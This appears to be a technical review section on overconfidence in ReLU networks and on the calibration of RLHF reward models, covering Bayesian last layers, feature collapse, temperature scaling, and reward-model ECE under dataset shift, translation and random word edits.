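Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up random noise images before a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Networks trained to give low confidence on noise usually needed larger factors (45.3 for CIFAR-10), but they also reached 99.9% confidence.

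Pixel values have limits, so a photograph can't be eight times brighter than white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to inputs with limits. But after they clipped the scaled noise back into the valid range, the ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%.

The theorem also doesn't imply high confidence on every unfamiliar input. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 0.95 on its own test images to 0.80 on images of house numbers. This drop was much too small, because house numbers belong to none of the network's classes.

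Radial basis function networks don't have this problem. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γd²), where d is the distance to a training example. Far from all the examples, every term approaches zero, so the logits do too, and softmax gives every class the same probability. Softmax alone therefore doesn't cause the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can rule out the problem in ReLU networks.

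### A Bayesian last layer

Another fix takes less compute because it limits confidence far from the training data without retraining the network. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) keep the trained network but replace its last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution over plausible weights. The distribution is centred on the trained weights and is widest in the directions where changing them hardly affects the loss.

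For an input with features φ, the margin is then uncertain, with mean m = μ · φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the weights. Averaging the predicted probability over all these weights gives approximately

confidence = σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

Moving out along a ray multiplies the features by t. The mean margin grows in proportion to t, but so does its standard deviation, and the ratio settles at a constant. With a mean margin of 0.5t and a variance of t², the limit is σ(0.5 / √(π/8)), or about 0.69. Dividing the margin by a temperature of 2 only postpones the rise:

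| Distance t | Plain network | Temperature of 2 | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.69 |

The limit depends on the variance. If the variance were 0.01t² instead of t², the same calculation would give a limit of 0.9997, which is too high to help in practice.

Kristiadi and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of easily confused classes and tested them on noise images scaled by 100. For a pair from CIFAR-10, the Bayesian layer lowered mean confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the 50% of a random guess. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. For a pair of handwritten digits, confidence on test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, which is probably well below the network's accuracy, since digits are easy to classify. Kristiadi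 and colleagues chose the width of the distribution partly by its effect on noise images, and they warn that too wide a distribution causes underconfidence on familiar data.

The theorem covers only two classes. With all ten digits, the Bayesian last layer still gave 99.9% mean confidence on noise scaled by 2,000, although the same method gave only 17.4% for ten-class CIFAR-10. Treating every layer as uncertain, which takes more computation, lowered the digit classifier's mean confidence to 55.6%.

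Even when the method works, confidence levels off above one half, because the variance grows only with the square of the distance. A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a term that makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. In the running example, with a variance of t³, confidence would drop to 0.52 at t = 100 and keep falling towards 0.5.

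### Feature collapse

Unfamiliar inputs often have ordinary features, although the discussion so far has assumed unusual ones. Training favors features that separate the classes, and a network can discard every other difference between inputs without increasing its training loss. A classifier that tells cats from dogs by the shape of their ears may give a fox the same features as a cat. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, known as feature collapse, as a reason distance and density in feature space can fail to capture epistemic uncertainty.

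After collapse, a method that uses only those features cannot distinguish the unfamiliar input from a familiar one. If the fox and some cat in the training data have the same φ, they also have the same m = μ · φ and the same v = φᵀΣφ, so a Bayesian last layer is exactly as confident about both. The distance in feature space from the fox to the nearest training example is also zero. An ensemble can do better, but only if its members learned their features separately and at least some of them have features that still differ between the fox and the cat.

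The usual remedy is to make the network preserve distances. Researchers require the feature extractor f to satisfy, for every pair of inputs,

L₁ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

with L₁ above zero. The left-hand inequality rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The right-hand one stops small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features.

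One way to keep distinct inputs apart inside a network is to build it from residual layers, f(x) = x + g(x), and limit how much g can stretch distances. Spectral normalisation does this by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. If g can stretch distances by a factor of at most 0.9, it can cancel at most nine-tenths of the distance between two inputs, so at least a tenth remains. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) reports close to ideal uncertainty with such a network on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points.

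The guarantee is much weaker in realistic networks. If each layer is guaranteed to keep only a tenth of the distance between two inputs, ten layers are guaranteed to keep only one ten-billionth of it. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that the inequalities can't hold when a network has fewer outputs than inputs, which is the normal case for images. It also notes that most researchers let g stretch distances by a factor of more than 1 because this works better in practice, and that doing so still improves the uncertainty estimates. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that a small limit on stretching can even make collapse worse by concentrating the features around their mean.

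Spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance, but *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that a suitable distance measure is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left can change it a lot by Euclidean distance without making it any less familiar.

### One temperature for every input

A single temperature can correct only one relation between margin and accuracy. Suppose a two-class network is right 88% of the time on validation data when its margin is 4. The best temperature is 2, because it reduces the margin to 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence. If the network is right only 73% of the time on shifted inputs with the same original margin, those inputs need a temperature of 4. The validation temperature makes confidence on the shifted inputs 15 percentage points too high, while a temperature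 of 4 would make confidence on the validation data too low by the same amount. Fitting one temperature to an even mixture gives about 2.8, which is wrong for both groups.

If accuracy at that margin fell to 40%, no temperature could make confidence match accuracy, because a two-class network's confidence in its own prediction can't go below 50%.

Temperature scaling also cannot change how a two-class network ranks inputs by confidence. If an unfamiliar input has a larger margin than a familiar one, the network will be more confident about it at every temperature. In an experiment by Kristiadi and colleagues on a pair of CIFAR-100 classes, temperature scaling lowered mean confidence on ordinary test images from 94.5% to 74.5%, while confidence on the scaled noise stayed at 100%.

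### Which causes apply to reward models?

A reward model usually consists of a language model that produces a vector of features h for each response and a linear layer, the head, that turns it into a score, r = w · h. The Bradley–Terry probability is therefore

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(w · (h − h′))

A Bradley–Terry reward model is a two-class linear classifier whose input is the difference between two feature vectors. It has the same loss as an ordinary two-class classifier, so training also favors larger margins. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure of these models, and adds a penalty that gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin.

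The ReLU theorem doesn't carry over easily to transformers. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be multiplied by ten. Attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so the network isn't piecewise linear. Most importantly, transformers normally rescale their final features to a roughly fixed length before passing them to the head. Multiplying the features by ten before this step barely changes them after it, so a margin of 0.5 stays at about 0.5.

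Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that this final normalisation limits a transformer's output. Normalisation inside the network doesn't guarantee a limit, because residual connections carry unnormalised values past it. When they tested small transformers on predicting polynomial values, the predictions flattened out at fixed limits as the inputs moved beyond the training range. Their networks weren't reward models, but the proof depends only on a continuous output layer applied to normalised features, so it should hold for a reward model with the same design.

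A high limit on the margin, however, still allows overconfidence. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) plot the lengths of reward models' final features in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. In a model based on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, these lengths are about 91 to 93, while the length of the head's weight vector w stays near 1. The largest possible margin is therefore about 2 × 92 = 184, and a margin of 10 already gives a confidence of 0.99995.

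For a model like this, "far from the training data" would have to mean an unusual direction instead of a large distance. Even a small change of direction can matter. If two responses have features of length 92 and differ along w, an angle of about 3 degrees between them gives a margin of 4.6 and a confidence of 0.99. This inference from the geometry shows that a reward model can be extremely confident about responses unlike any in its training data, but measurements would be needed to show how often that happens.

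Some evidence suggests that margins grow in this way. Hong and colleagues found that training moved the features of preferred and rejected responses further apart while barely changing the length of w. They attribute reward models' loss of accuracy on unseen prompts and responses to excessive variation in the lengths of the feature vectors.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adds that the size of each training update depends on the distance between the two feature vectors as well as on the prediction error. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request are far apart and cause large updates, while two programs that differ by one bug are close together and cause small ones, even when the reward model ranks them wrongly. Since the margin can't exceed the length of w times this distance, the model should reach high confidence more easily on pairs that look very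 different, whether or not the difference matters to people. Xie and colleagues also tried an extra normalisation step before the head, which stabilised the scale of the features but didn't even out the distances between pairs. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed at 72.25%. They didn't measure calibration.

Evidence from other transformers is mildly encouraging. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* found that simple OOD detectors worked better on average with a transformer than with a residual network, and Minderer and colleagues found that Vision Transformers lost calibration more slowly under shift. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the final normalisation. When Naim and colleagues trained a transformer without it, the limit on the output disappeared but the error still rose sharply under shift.

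Feature collapse can occur without large margins or long feature vectors, so normalising the features doesn't protect against it. Suppose a reward model's features encode that an answer is fluent and well organised but barely encode whether it is true. A polished false answer will then get nearly the same score as a polished true one. A Bayesian head on those features will also give nearly the same uncertainty for both, and that uncertainty will be low if the training data contained many polished true answers. A later section covers the experiments with Bayesian heads.

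## How well calibrated are reward models on held-out preference data?

Reward models are often fairly well calibrated on held-out comparisons from the same source as their training data, where an ECE of a few hundredths is common. On benchmarks built from other data, published ECEs range from below 0.1 to nearly 0.2. A low ECE doesn't always indicate a better reward model, because noisy training labels or a correction fitted to the benchmark can also lower it.

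### Early measurements

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported an early calibration check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They grouped held-out comparisons by the difference between the two responses' scores and plotted how often people had preferred the higher-scoring response. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts an accuracy of 73% for a difference of 1 and 88% for a difference of 2. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed this curve closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, at least for responses like those in the training data. Their models are now several generations old, but later studies use much the same check.

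*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at the effect of mixing data. It uses five preference datasets, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, assistant conversations, question answering with web sources, and summaries. The table gives the average ECE on held-out pairs from these datasets. The last column is for MORE, the training method the paper proposes.

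| Base model | Separate model for each dataset | One model for all five | One model for all five, with MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

(Before any preference training, the same networks were right about half the time and had ECEs of 0.12–0.15.)

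Mixing the datasets worsened calibration for every base model. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, average accuracy rose from 69% to 70%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the worse calibration.

MORE reweights the five datasets in every training batch. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on dataset i with respect to the scoring head, MORE chooses the weights λᵢ that

minimise ‖Σ λᵢ gᵢ‖², with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

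Suppose two datasets have gradients at right angles, with lengths of 3 and 1. Their weights are then 0.1 and 0.9, so the dataset with the larger gradient gets a much smaller weight. The weighting is meant to keep what the datasets have in common and suppress what is specific to each.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the poorer calibration to "over-rewarding", in which ordinary training produces extreme scores. Their figures only partly support this. On helpfulness pairs, the unusually large margins among the mixed 7-billion-parameter model's correct predictions averaged 1.05, compared with 0.81 with MORE. Those margins correspond to confidences of 0.74 and 0.69, which are not very extreme for models that get about 72% of these pairs right. A higher ECE doesn't show that the scores were too extreme either, because underconfidence also raises ECE.

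### Does lower calibration error give a better policy?

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether reward models with lower ECE train better language models. In a form of rejection sampling, the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca wrote four responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on those picks. The two reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were almost equally accurate on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs (72.4% with ordinary training and 72.3% with MORE), but ECE was 0.028 with ordinary training and 0.014 with MORE. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the Alpaca fine-tuned on the MORE model's choices in 45% of comparisons and the other Alpaca in 32%, with 23% ties. The results with the two Pythia models were similar.

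In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models with MORE on two to five of the datasets. ECE fell as the number of datasets rose, and the reward models with lower ECE produced policies that GPT-4 rated higher. They conclude that calibration and alignment performance are positively correlated.

Calibration can't have directly caused the correlation in this set-up, because rejection sampling, like best-of-n sampling, uses only the order of the scores. The two reward models must have ranked some of Alpaca's responses differently, despite their nearly equal accuracy on the test pairs. Lower ECE may have accompanied better rankings without causing them. Adding datasets also changed what the reward models learned, which could have improved the policies by itself.

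Calibration could matter directly in reinforcement learning, where the size of a reward affects the size of the update. Zeng and colleagues tested only rejection sampling and say that other methods need further study.

### How label noise lowers ECE

Worse training labels can also lower ECE. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated preference labels, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response counts as correct. ECE was 0.183 with the original labels and 0.086 after they swapped the labels in 30% of the training pairs. At that noise level, reward models of several sizes kept 93–95% of their original accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

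A short calculation explains both results. If people prefer a response with probability p and a share ε of the labels are then swapped, the best prediction of the noisy label is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With ε = 0.3, this equals 0.3 + 0.4p. A preference of 1 becomes 0.7, and a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.66. The order of the predictions doesn't change, so accuracy can stay the same. For pairs with preferences close to 0.5, the effect is about the same as dividing the margins by a temperature of 2.5. The noise therefore acts as crude temperature scaling for an overconfident model.

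The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model kept only 79% of its original accuracy on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues released. At a noise rate of 50%, the labels carry no information, so the best prediction is 0.5 for every pair, which gives an ECE of zero.

### Comparing four uncertainty methods

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four ways of attaching an uncertainty to a reward model's scores:

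- an ensemble of 20 small scoring heads on a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust all the layers of the language model;
- dropout in a model trained by direct preference optimization, whose reward for a response depends on how much more probable training has made that response;
- a Bayesian linear head, which applies the Bayesian last layer described earlier to the scoring layer.

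Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u, which give an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The constant β is 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The bounds on a preference probability come from putting the two scores at opposite ends of their intervals. Suppose two responses score 1.0 and 0.2, each with an uncertainty of 0.3, and β is 2. The margin is 0.8, with bounds of −0.4 and 2.0, so the preference probability is 0.69, with bounds of 0.40 and 0.88.

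*RewardUQ* reports ECE for the probabilities and a separate error for the bounds. The bound error is the average amount by which observed frequencies fall outside the bounds. A low bound error shows that the bounds were wide enough, but they may have been too wide to be useful, since bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would have no error. The main ranking score makes up for this by rewarding confident correct predictions and penalising confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses' scores don't overlap.

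The researchers chose the settings for each method on UltraFeedback, using about 62,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. They discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, chose the remaining one with the best ranking score, and tested it on RewardBench. They also trained on two other datasets, of 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from the Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They limited the adapter and dropout methods to models of up to 4 billion parameters because those methods need more computation.

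On RewardBench, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01 for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, the two models whose calibration results are plotted in detail. These figures come after a selection step that favoured good calibration, although on different data. Across all models and training sets, ECE typically stayed below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04. One exception was the ensemble of heads on Qwen3-32B, whose bound error rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting.

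No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. They did very well when they started from a Skywork model, but when they started from a general-purpose Qwen3 they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can change the features. This is expected, because a head on a frozen model can use only the distinctions that the features already encode. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that many of them would have got better results from a model already trained on preferences.

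The paper's two remarks about overconfidence seem to conflict. Ranking scores improved less and less as the models grew, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in larger models. But their calibration plots show that smaller models were slightly overconfident in their more confident predictions, although most of those models' probabilities were close to 0.5. Both remarks could be true, because the ranking score depends on whether intervals overlap, while the plots depend only on the predicted probabilities.

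The ranking score is weak evidence about larger models, however. For an accuracy of A, it is

confident correct share / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − confident wrong share / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

Suppose 40% of all predictions are confident and correct, and 5% are confident and wrong. The score is 0.49 at an accuracy of 60%, but 0.34 at 80%. A model can therefore get a lower score when it becomes more accurate, even if it doesn't make confident mistakes more often. In the experiments, larger models also made confident correct predictions more often, which raised their scores, but the formula could still account for some of the levelling off. The ECEs from Zeng and colleagues don't settle the question either, since the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were almost equally well calibrated on the mixed data.

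*RewardUQ* tested the methods outside a reinforcement learning loop to measure the quality of their uncertainty estimates without the complications of policy training. The results therefore apply to fixed sets of responses and can't show whether the intervals widen when a policy starts producing responses that exploit the reward model.

### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

Calibration and accuracy tend to go together when researchers compare many reward models on the same benchmark. Thies and colleagues examined the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where most prompts come with four responses, one of them correct. They left out the "Ties" category, in which several answers can be correct. To get probabilities they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

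P(response i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / Σ e^(rⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. (The formula printed in their appendix leaves out the exponentials. Reward scores can be negative, so it would sometimes give negative probabilities, and presumably the actual calculation included them.)

Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, though imperfectly. Among the categories, it tracked accuracy most closely for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a reward model notices off-topic responses, and least closely for Math and for following precise instructions. In an explanation they did not test, Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in Safety and Focus, whereas a single mistake can make a mathematical answer wrong and confidence may not reflect it.

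Some of the correlation is probably arithmetic. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, while one that is right 70% of the time can be overconfident by up to 30.

### Why the published figures can't be ranked

ECEs are hard to compare between papers, and two ordinal reward models from 2026 are an example. Ordinal models learn from graded labels instead of pairs. *WildReward* uses four grades of user satisfaction, which another language model inferred from people's follow-up messages. The network predicts the probabilities that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. Scores therefore lie between 1 and 4, and the difference between two scores is not the log-odds of a preference.

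To turn that difference into a confidence, the researchers used Platt scaling:

confidence = σ(a × difference + b)

They fitted a and b on half of the "Normal" pairs in the RM-Bench benchmark and measured calibration on the other half. A low ECE after this step means that larger score differences go with higher accuracy on RM-Bench, and that two constants are enough to describe the relation. These constants could be wrong for other data, as a temperature fitted on clean photographs can be wrong for blurred ones.

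The other ordinal model, OPRM, has a reported ECE of 5.18%, against 26.72% for its baseline. A comparison within one paper can be informative if both models face the same test. Setting 5.18% beside a figure from another paper is not, unless the test data and the calculation match, and they rarely do:

| Study | Test data | How the study gets its confidence | Correction fitted to the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
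| Zeng and colleagues | Held-out pairs from the five training sources | Bradley–Terry | No |
| Shen and colleagues | RewardBench | Bradley–Terry, with each pair in both orders | No |
| *RewardUQ* | RewardBench, averaged over four categories | Bradley–Terry, with each pair in both orders | No |
| Thies and colleagues | RewardBench 2, four responses per prompt | Plackett–Luce, pooling all four probabilities | No |
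| *WildReward* | Half of RM-Bench Normal | Platt scaling of the score difference | Yes |

The definition of confidence alone can change ECE by a factor of two. Suppose a reward model always assigns a probability of 0.9 to its top-ranked response out of four, and that response is correct 70% of the time. Using only the top response's probability, as one would for pairs, gives an ECE of 0.2. Thies and colleagues instead pool all four probabilities. The other three responses each get a probability of 0.033 and are each correct 10% of the time, a gap of 0.067. Averaging the gaps over all four responses gives an ECE of 0.1 for the same predictions.

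The number of bins and the size of the test set also affect the result. Zeng et al. and Thies et al. both use ten bins, but if the bins span 0 to 1, only five cover confidences above 0.5.

A paper's written definition of ECE may also differ from the calculation it used. Zeng and colleagues' formula uses the probability of the response that people preferred, which is the pair-ordering mistake described earlier. Their ECEs are too small to have come from that formula, so they probably used the probability of the response the model preferred.

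### Calibrated to whose preferences?

The probability a reward model should give a response depends on whether the labels record individual people's choices or one correct answer per prompt. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A in each of 100 pairs, and a reward model gives A a probability of 0.7 each time. If each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, about 70 of the labels will favour A, and the model is perfectly calibrated. If the labels record the majority's choice, all 100 favour A, and the same model looks underconfident, with an ECE of 0.3. A model that gave A a probability of 1 would have an ECE of zero on the majority labels and 0.3 on the individual choices.

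Disagreement on this scale is realistic. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time on general instructions. If a share p of annotators choose the more popular response in a pair, two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An average agreement of 73% therefore limits the average p to about 84%. No reward model could predict individual annotators' choices on such pairs more accurately than that, and a calibrated model's average confidence would be no higher, though higher confidence is appropriate on a benchmark of clear-cut answers.

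One response to this problem is to make the annotators' disagreement the training target. Halpern and colleagues (2025), as described by Thies and colleagues, train an ensemble of reward functions so that its combined prediction matches the distribution of annotators' preferences. The ensemble's members disagree because the annotators do, so their spread represents aleatoric uncertainty and would mislead a developer who used it to look for gaps in the training data.

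Current reward models are much less accurate on human choices than on benchmarks such as RewardBench. *WildReward* lists INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as right on 95.1% of RewardBench and 64.2% of the human-preference part of another benchmark, PPE. Disagreement between people may explain only part of the gap, because the pairs also differ in other ways. To be calibrated on both, INF-ORM would need an average confidence about 31 percentage points lower on the human choices.

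## What happens to reward-model calibration on shifted and adversarial preference data?

Reward models usually become less accurate on shifted preference data, but their calibration doesn't always get worse. In an early direct test, ECE rose when the responses were unfamiliar but fell when only the prompts were unfamiliar. Adversarial edits, which are chosen to cause mistakes, can reverse many of a reward model's preferences. Most studies of these edits report the reward model's error rate but not its confidence, so their evidence about calibration is indirect.

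### Translated prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one OpenAssistant reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model by current standards. Each test pair consisted of two English summaries of the same text, much like the model's training data. To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original preference labels.

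The table averages results across the three languages. Its last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 | 81% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 | 86% |
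| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 | 84% |

If the last column is right, translating the responses lowered the model's accuracy by nearly 7 points but its confidence by only about 1 point. Translating the prompts lowered confidence by about 6 points and accuracy by 2, which improved calibration because the model was already overconfident. LeVine and colleagues call this improvement very slight, although it removed a quarter of the original error. The pattern was the same in each language.

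The model was poorly calibrated even before the shift. Its ECE on English summaries was 0.145, far above the 0.028–0.057 that Zeng and colleagues measured on held-out pairs. Translating the responses raised its ECE by only 0.055.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the labels. If people preferred a summary because it was better written, machine translation could remove that advantage, and no reward model could recover the original choice. Separating this effect from the reward model's own errors would require people to judge the translated summaries.

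### Random word changes

Translation produces only one size of shift. To vary the size, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability of a change step by step, and repeated each test ten times. At a probability of 25%, for example, the changes added "juryman" and "trombidiid" to a sentence asking whether a relationship could be fixed.

With mild changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so overconfidence and ECE rose. With heavier changes, confidence dropped quickly and caught up with accuracy, and ECE was lower than on the unaltered summaries. The translated summaries gave results similar to those for summaries with about 15% of their words changed. LeVine and colleagues suggest that pretraining on many languages made translated text fairly familiar to the model.

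Changes to the prompts mattered much less. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected. It is impossible to check a summary against random words, so the model was presumably scoring the summaries largely on their own qualities, such as fluency.

LeVine and colleagues describe calibration on the most heavily altered responses as "excellent", which it was when measured by ECE. But they also warn that the original preference may not hold once the responses are this garbled. If neither garbled summary is better than the other, the label is effectively random. Every reward model will then be right about half the time, and any model that outputs probabilities near 0.5 will look calibrated.

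The Brier score reflects the loss of information even when ECE does not. Suppose the model had a confidence of 0.868 on every English pair and was right on 72.3% of them. Its ECE would be 0.145 and its Brier score 0.221. If its confidence and accuracy both fell to 50%, its ECE would improve to zero, but its Brier score would worsen to 0.25.

A model should still be less confident on nonsense. If the model's confidence had stayed at 0.868 on the coin-flip pairs, its Brier score would have been 0.385. Ovadia and colleagues found that some image classifiers did stay confident on inputs with no correct answer.

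However, a preference probability near 0.5 only shows that two nonsense summaries have similar scores, and both scores could be high. A developer training a policy needs to know whether the reward model scores nonsense below a sensible response to the same prompt, which this comparison doesn't test.

### Detecting shift with an energy score

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect shifted pairs from the reward model's scores alone. They adapted the energy score, a method from image classification:

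S = −log(e^r(x,y) + e^r(x,y′))

A higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. Scores of 3 and 1 give an energy of −3.13, while scores of −1 and −3 give 0.87. Both pairs have a margin of 2 and therefore a confidence of 0.88, but the second looks less familiar because its scores are lower.

The standard measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a random shifted pair gets a higher energy than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The energy score reached 73% for translated responses, 63% for translated prompts and 77% when both were translated. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted 71% of pairs with translated responses and 60% of fully translated pairs. Heavier word changes were easier to detect, and the energy score detected them better than the reward model's own confidence did.

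The method needs only the output scores, so a developer can use it without access to the reward model's internals or training data. But it assumes that scores are larger for inputs that resemble the training data. This tends to be true of a classifier, whose logit for "cat" is usually large for inputs that look like the cats it was trained on. The assumption fits reward models badly because their scores are supposed to measure quality, so two bad English summaries could have a higher energy than two good French ones.

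The arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley–Terry scores causes another problem, because raising it by 10 lowers the energy by 10. Optimization makes this worse, because a policy that learns to earn higher scores also lowers the energy of its responses. A response that exploits an error in the reward model would therefore tend to look more familiar than one that doesn't. LeVine and colleagues tested translated and garbled text, where this problem doesn't arise.

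### Training on one preference dataset and testing on another

Developers are more likely to use a reward model on another kind of preference data than on garbled text. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how accuracy changes when the preference data changes. They trained a reward model on each of three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, then tested it on all three datasets in the same group. The table shows the helpfulness results for reward models based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and trained on the original labels.

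| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Some datasets are harder than others, so the loss is fairly measured by comparing each model's accuracy on a dataset with that of the model trained on that dataset. Across the Llama models and a matching set based on Qwen3, the loss averages 8.4 percentage points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. In a few harmlessness cases, the model trained on a different dataset did better. The Llama model trained on the RAIL dataset was right on 96.5% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself was right on 89.3%.

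Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use it as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the pairs used to train the 8-billion-parameter one. After ordinary training on HelpSteer3 with these labels, the larger model was right on 75.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, a small loss, but on only 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, not far above chance.

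Across all the unfamiliar datasets, models trained on weak labels from a different dataset were on average 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on the test dataset's true labels. About 1.2 of those points came from the weak labels. Models trained on true labels from a different dataset still lost the other 5.2 points, so better labels alone wouldn't recover them.

The paper's remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the reward model for moving its final-layer features away from those of the pretrained network. It cut the part of the loss due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 and raised the 54.4% reported above to 61.2%. It doesn't always help. The Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR was right on 56.8% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, while the weak model that labelled its training data was right on 59.4%.

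The cause of the drop in accuracy is unclear because the datasets differ in many ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Humans compared the responses in both of these datasets, whereas GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback. Some of the apparent errors may therefore reflect differences in the annotators' preferences.

Le and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results show how much confidence would need to change to stay calibrated, but not whether it changed. A calibrated model trained on HelpSteer3 would have an average confidence of 79% on that dataset and would need to drop to 61% on Anthropic Helpful. If its confidence stayed at 79%, it would be overconfident by 18 points. But from Anthropic Harmless to PKU-SafeRLHF, the Llama model's accuracy rises from 72.5% to 92.6%, so it would be underconfident by 20 points if its confidence stayed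 at 72.5%. Lowering confidence on all unfamiliar data would therefore correct the first error but increase the second.

### When does an accuracy figure prove overconfidence?

Accuracy alone can prove that a reward model is overconfident, but only if it falls below 50%. The model's confidence in the response it prefers is never below 0.5, and ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Therefore

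ECE ≥ 0.5 − accuracy

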